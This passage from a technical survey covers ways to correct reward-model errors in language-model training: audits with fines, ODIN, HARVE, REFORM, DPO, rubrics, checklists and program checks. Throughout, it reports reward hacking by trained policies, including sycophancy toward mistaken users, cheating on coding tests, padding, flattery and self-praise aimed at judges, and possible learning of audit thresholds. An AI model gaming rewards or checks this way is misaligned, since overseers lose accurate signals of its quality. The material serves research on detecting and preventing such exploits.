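A stronger judge can also correct scores while the policy trains. Running it on every response may cost too much, so developers can audit only some. Wang and colleagues used their gold reward as the stronger judge and tested how often to audit and how severely to penalise inflated scores, using the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model from their testbed.

An unaudited response earned its proxy reward. An audited response earned its gold reward minus a fine:

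gold − F · max(0, proxy − gold − τ)

Here τ is the amount of inflation the audit allows, and F sets the size of the fine. Suppose a response has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.5, and τ is 1. The inflation is 1.5, so the excess over τ is 0.5. The fine is 25 points with F = 50 and 2.5 points with F = 5. If the auditor checks 2% of responses when F = 50 and 20% when F = 5, the expected fine is 0.5 points in both cases. A simple economic model of deterrence would predict the same result from both.

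Each policy trained for 600 steps with RLOO. Two language models from another family then compared its responses with the starting model's.

| Training | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|
| No audit | 66.6% |
| Audits of 2%, F = 50 | 67.2% |
| Audits of 5%, F = 20 | 70.8% |
| Audits of 20%, F = 5 | 71.4% |
| Audits of 5%, no fine | 68.0% |
| Targeted audits, F = 20 | 73.1% |
| Length penalty | 60.4% |
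| Lower of two reward models' scores | 61.4% |

Frequent mild audits improved judged quality, but rare severe ones barely changed it. Each tenfold increase in frequency raised the win rate by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the gain appeared by 5%.

The way RLOO computes advantages helps explain the result. With eight responses per prompt, a fine of 25 points on one response lowers the average against which each of the other seven is compared. This raises their advantages by 25/7, or about 3.6 points, however good or bad they are. A fine of 2.5 points raises them by less than 0.4. Rare severe fines therefore outweigh the differences in quality that the policy should learn from. Wang and colleagues also attribute part of the effect to the variance of the training signal. Audits without fines gained only 1.4 points, so most of the benefit at 5% came from the fines, not the extra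 gold scores.

In the targeted version, the auditor checked responses that the policy's usual reward model scored much higher than a reward model from another family did. This gave the best result, but the two models' scores diverged as the policy changed, so the share of audited responses rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Per audit, targeted checks were about as effective as random ones. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the audit threshold. The policy may have begun to learn the rule, though the excess over random audits could be due to chance.

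This experiment used full reinforcement learning, but with only one small policy, one reward model and two or three runs per condition. No people judged the responses. An auditor that makes the same errors as the labellers would not catch those errors, however often it checked.

### Removing a known bias

The length penalty in the table shortened responses to 152 tokens but made their judged quality lower than with no correction. It penalises every long response, including those that are long because they are thorough. A better correction would remove only the part of the score that rewards length for its own sake.

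ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed to do this with two final layers on the same network. During training, one layer learns the part of the labellers' choices that correlates with response length, and the other learns the rest. Developers then discard the length layer and train the policy on the other. Beigi and colleagues included ODIN in their PPO experiments. Replacing an ordinary reward model with ODIN shortened the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's average response from 341 tokens to 192 and raised its win rate over the starting model from 56% to 62%.

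The same design can handle other features, but developers have to know the feature and be able to measure it. *HARVE*, by Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), starts instead from examples of the reward model's mistakes and edits its final layer without any further training. A scalar reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, w · h, where h lists the features of a response and w their weights. The researchers take pairs in which the reward model scored a flawed response above a sound one and average the differences between their features. After scaling to length 1, this gives a direction v. The edited weights are

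w − α (w · v) v

where α sets the strength of the edit. If there are several kinds of mistake, the method removes the part of w that lies along any of their directions.

Suppose that a reward model uses two features, accuracy and polish, with weights of 1 and 2. The flawed responses are less accurate and more polished, so v is (−0.6, 0.8). A step in that direction raises the score by 1 × (−0.6) + 2 × 0.8 = 1. With α = 1, the weights become 1.6 and 1.2, and the same step no longer changes the score. With α = 1.25, they become 1.75 and 1, and the step lowers the score by 0.25. The researchers chose values of α from 1.1 to 2.5, so their edits always reversed the step's effect on the score.

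They tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers matched for length and structure, many of them about law and compliance. In one set, the flawed answer left out necessary caveats, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time. The edit raised the share of correct choices by 15 to 36 percentage points on the kinds of mistake it targeted, more than fine-tuning on the same examples did. On other kinds, the share changed by −2 to +4 points. Side effects on a separate benchmark were larger for some models. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 32% to 64% on difficult chat pairs but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics.

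These results come from fixed pairs of responses. Training a policy on the edited scores would push it toward whatever the new weights overvalue, and the results don't show how soon that would produce a new mistake.

### Training on mis-scored responses

Developers can also search for a reward model's unknown mistakes before a policy exploits them. In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use REFORM, a method that generates responses the reward model scores wrongly. It steers a policy that normally writes good responses towards low scores, and a policy trained on reversed labels towards high scores. When a new response reverses the reward model's ranking of a pair, the researchers add it to the data with the correct label and retrain the reward model. They run these searches for only 5% of the original pairs.

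Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained 7-billion-parameter reward models on fixed pairs of responses and found them more robust to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspelt harmful words. They also used the new reward models to train policies with PPO and DPO and to select responses with best-of-n, and report that response quality did not fall. This is evidence that the correction did little harm in training, but it does not show that the correction prevented overoptimisation. The new labels also depend on the two policies writing good and bad responses as intended, and Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could check these labels.

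Beigi and colleagues train a policy to exploit the reward model. A second network, the auditor, learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal features, and the policy and auditor train in competition. They then train a new policy with PPO, multiplying each response's score by the auditor's estimate of how likely the response is to be genuine, raised to a chosen power.

They compared this with several alternatives. Adv-RM, an earlier method, retrains the reward model on responses that the members of an ensemble disagree about. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy.

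| | Gave in to a mistaken user | Helpfulness score | Response length in tokens | Cheated on coding tests | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
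| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor did best on every measure except helpfulness, where it came within a point of ordinary PPO. Adv-RM looks for disagreement between reward models, so, like ensembles, it misses errors that all the models share. Retraining on the exploits reduced bad behaviour further, but not as far as the auditor did.

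ODIN targets length, but the policy trained with it also gave in to users less often and cheated less. The policy's helpfulness fell by 12 points, so part of the improvement may have occurred because training changed the policy less overall. The researchers ran all the rival methods themselves and used ground-truth measures to check the auditor's examples of genuine responses.

Multiplying by the auditor's estimate works as intended only for positive scores. With an estimate of 0.1 and a power of 1, a suspicious response's score falls from 5 to 0.5, but a score of −5 rises to −0.5, so looking suspicious increases the reward. Developers therefore have to set the zero point of the scores before they use this method. The auditor also stays fixed while the new policy trains. Beigi and colleagues expect it to remain reliable because it learned from a policy trained to evade it, but it still makes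 errors, and a longer training run would give the new policy more opportunity to exploit them.

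## Remedies that replace the learned score

Developers can also train a policy without a separate reward model's score by fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, scoring responses against written criteria, or checking answers with a program. Each method relies on different assumptions to make the policy follow users' preferences.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on comparisons with a single loss. They start from the exact optimum q, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(score/β) and divides by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

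r(x, y) = β · log( q(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the score difference r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) of the Bradley–Terry loss. Substituting for both scores, and writing π for the policy in training, gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

The quantity β · log(π/π₀), which researchers call the implicit reward, now replaces the score. In the beach example at β = 1, the optimal policy raises summary C from 5% to 42% and summary B from 25% to 29%, so their implicit rewards are 2.13 and 0.13. Each is 0.87 lower than the original scores of 3 and 1, because log Z(x) has been subtracted from both. The rewards for C and B still differ by 2, which matches the labellers' 88% preference for C.

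Each DPO update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. As in reward-model training, a surprising label causes a larger update. Rafailov and colleagues found that the policy could degenerate without this weighting.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) did at least as well as proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the original DPO paper's tests on summaries and dialogue, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it was much simpler to run.

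Like RLHF, DPO relies on the comparisons to record what users want. It makes the third premise true by definition, since every policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. But the implicit reward still has to score the policy's responses correctly, including those that nobody compared. The low ranking accuracy of DPO policies suggests that it may not even fit the compared pairs well.

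### Overoptimisation without a reward model

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on how the probabilities of its two responses have changed relative to each other. Suppose the training data compare only B and C. A policy that gives C 1.48% of the time, B 1% and the false summary D the other 97.5% has the same loss as the optimal policy. Where the remaining probability goes depends only on how the network generalises.

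In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied a toy problem with a single comparison between two sequences. During training, both sequences became less likely, and some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

They then trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. When β allowed a large divergence, the policy performed best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

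One of the other losses, IPO, led to less overoptimisation, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between two implicit rewards widens, so if a pair has a single label, nothing in the loss stops the gap from growing. IPO instead penalises any departure from a fixed gap.

The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. In Gao and colleagues' earlier experiments, policy size mattered little, but larger reward models delayed the decline. A DPO policy also acts as its own reward model, which may be why its size matters here.

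For models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward showed a clear relationship with the win rate, so developers cannot use either to decide when to stop training.

### When a separate reward model helps

In theory, DPO and RLHF give the same policy if the networks can represent both the true reward and the optimal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they cannot. It compares DPO with two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then optimises a policy against it. The table gives the results, measured as average true reward minus the KL penalty, for unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

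| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Two-stage at least as good | Either can be better |

A reward model that is too simple loses information from the comparisons, and the policy trained on it cannot recover that information. DPO avoids this loss because it trains the policy directly on the comparisons. But if the policy is the weaker model, DPO may produce a policy with a lower average reward than two-stage training does. Two-stage training still learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent, whereas DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels. Online DPO does not always match the average reward of two-stage training either.

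With limited data, a reward model is also easier to learn than a policy, because it only scores finished responses, while a policy must choose each token based on how the response is likely to continue. Shi and colleagues prove this advantage for an example with two-token responses, in which only k of d features affect the reward. After n comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks in proportion to k · log(d)/n, and DPO's in proportion to d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k · log(d) is about 345, so the reward model needs roughly a third as many comparisons, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes a fitting method designed to find a small set of relevant features, and ordinary reward-model training doesn't use one.

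Experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model agreed with the theory. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they trained only the reward model's last block and final layer. When comparisons were scarce, the reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward. These were small tests in which the researchers had deliberately weakened one model, and a developer usually does not know which model is weaker. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy, but the reward model was not necessarily the weaker one, because judging a response may take a smaller network than writing one.

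### Written criteria

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had labellers mark individual errors instead of choosing between whole answers. They trained a separate reward model to detect each type of error: irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false sentences, and missing information. In one example, a user asks whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. The answer wrongly says that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The reward model for false sentences lowers the reward for the first sentence and raises it for the second. Policies trained this way made fewer errors of all three types than policies trained on preferences between whole answers.

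A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, so developers no longer need comparisons. But the criteria have to describe what users want, the judge has to apply them correctly to the policy's responses, and training still has to produce a policy that meets them.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

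r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The table applies these weights to an invented rubric for the beach post.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that this is a first date | 1.0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
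| Says that they will cycle to the beach | 0.7 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mentions the poster's nerves | 0.3 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids claims that the post rules out | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reward | | 0.31 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives C 85% of the time and the false summary D less than 0.1%. The fourth criterion covers D however rare it is, unlike the learned reward model. If the rubric left out that criterion, or the judge failed to notice the swimming, C and D would both score 1.00. Even with a perfect judge, the weights give D a slightly higher score than B, which is short but true.

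Gunjal and colleagues used a language model to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO, using GPT-4o Mini as the judge. They tested on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| What the judge used to rate responses in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
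| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The judge read all of a rubric's criteria and gave a single rating, which worked better overall than the weighted sum. The test favours rubrics because its answers are also scored with rubrics, again by GPT-4o Mini. But training with rubrics also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% relative to training with ratings given without a rubric or reference answer. The study did not compare rubrics with a reward model trained on preferences.

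### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) does make that comparison. Its method first generates responses of varying quality to an instruction. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then lists the ways a response could fail, writing each as a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. The same model rates each response on each question 25 times, and the method averages the ratings. Where a program can check the requirement exactly, the program's result counts for half of the score.

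The researchers scored pairs of responses to instructions from real users, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some criterion, and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on them with DPO. For comparison, they also had two leading reward models and the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist choose the better responses.

| Source of the choices | FollowBench | InFoBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
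|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 68.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 70.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 68.9 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Checklists | 75.3 | 84.1 | 72.6 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a response meets explicit requirements, and checklists did best on all of them (the IFEval column uses the strict score for whole prompts). The Skywork reward model did better on the other two, which use more general requests, and its lead on AlpacaEval was wide. The paper's title is therefore an overstatement. Checklists also require far more computation, because rating the responses took about four days on eight large GPUs.

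The two reward models were much more accurate than the checklists on RewardBench, but higher accuracy again did not produce the better policy on every test. Early versions of the checklist method led to reward hacking, in which the policy sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added a criterion to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly.

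Using a much smaller model as the judge can cut the cost. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, giving it a prompt, a response and one criterion. When the model wrote its verdict as text, its agreement with GPT-4o was only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. A linear classifier trained to predict GPT-4o's verdict from the unchanged model's internal features raised the score to 0.84. An 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts scored only 0.61.

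They also used the classifier as the reward in GRPO on science questions, and the policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With the 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, the score reached 0.594, and that judge took 10.7 times as long. However, the classifier is itself a learned scorer, with the same design as a scalar reward model except that it scores one criterion at a time and learns from GPT-4o instead of people. People who checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts from a related dataset agreed with 90.9% of them by weight, and most disagreements were about qualities such as completeness and clarity.

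### How policies exploit rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates a judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. It compares the judge used in training with three leading models from other families. The training judge sometimes accepted criteria that the other three rejected. A stronger judge did this less often, but it could not make up for important failures that the rubric left out. Judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the model from before training when they did not.

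*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that common exploits include flattery, self-praise and padding. It adds known biases to a judge to study how reward hacking begins.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step to reduce the reward for such shortcuts. The same shortened rubric applies to all responses to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the score when that criterion is omitted. But this method cannot help with a failure that no criterion covers.

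### Judges without a reference answer

A judge that does not know the right answer may reward one that merely looks right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with school mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered the problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. Over two rounds, the share of accepted answers rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge did not become more lenient.

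Other judge models also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after the first round of training. The share accepted rose from 57% to 77% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Even when a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to accept an answer, the share rose from 44% to 55%. Combining the judges could not remove the error because they all responded to how plausible an answer looked.

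The experiment deliberately made the problem severe by requiring the policy to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. A judge can overstate a policy's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, about 80% here. When the policy could reason first, it answered 84% of a related set of problems correctly, and after training the judge overstated its accuracy by only about 9 percentage points.

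When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed its own error rate, which is about 7% on these problems. When Zhou used the judge that committed to its answer first to supply the reward, it continued to reject wrong answers throughout training.

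This clarifies when reasoning helps a judge, which the mixed results on creative writing had left unclear. The judge's reasoning has to be independent of the answer it is judging. The method also needs an answer short enough to compare exactly, so it would not work for a summary of the beach post.

### Checks by a program

For some tasks, a program can decide whether a response is correct by comparing its final answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a check is a rubric with a single criterion. If the check is exact, it scores every response correctly, even unfamiliar ones. The method can still fail if the check doesn't cover what users want or if the policy doesn't learn from it.

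The share of users' requests that programs can check is uncertain, because many combine requirements that a program can verify with others that it cannot. In one example from the checklist study, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" A program that checked whether the output was in Spanish gave full marks both to a correct translation and to a string of fragments from several languages. The language model that judged responses against the checklist gave the fragments zero. No program could check any of the criteria for a question about how dyspraxia affects command in the fire service.

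Training worked best with both the programs' and the judge's scores. On FollowBench, using both gave 75.3, compared with 73.6 for the programs' scores alone and 73.8 for the judge's alone.

A program can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain each decision by naming the features that determined it. The rules cover only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out exactly which features matter. The researchers trained the policy against faulty checkers and measured its true score with this exact program.

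One faulty checker tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. If three features matter and the policy names eight, including those three, the faulty checker gives full marks. The exact reward combines precision (3/8) with recall (1) and gives 0.55. Naming only the three relevant features would earn full marks from both the faulty checker and the exact reward.

| Checker used in training | Score from that checker | True score |
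|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.731 |
| Exact | – | 0.871 |
| Are the named features enough? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Are all the relevant features named? | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

With the first two faulty checkers, the policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The last checker scored only the decision and ignored the explanation. Soon every response stated the right decision and got the same score, so the policy had no way to learn the rest of the task. It learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

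The researchers could predict these failures without training a policy. They tested each checker on pairs of explanations of known quality and measured how often it scored the worse one higher, counting ties as half. The checker that used only the decision had an error rate of 50% because it could not distinguish the explanations. The one that tested whether the named features were enough had an error rate of 21%, but it did more harm because it rewarded padding. In ten repeat runs with other models and settings, this checker always lowered the true score relative to the exact reward, though by varying amounts.

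Using a language model as a judge did no harm in this experiment. The judge only had to identify which features an explanation named, and an exact program checked whether those features mattered. Zhou's judge also had to determine what was correct.

### Where learned reward models remain

Developers often combine several of these methods. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 use preference data for DPO, while DeepSeek R1 still trains reward models on preferences. All three also use programs to check outputs, so they use preferences mainly for qualities that a program cannot check.

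Rubrics can fill some of the same gap. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes an experiment that used program checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either method alone. Rubrics can also supplement a program's check when the answer is known, for example by penalising faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.
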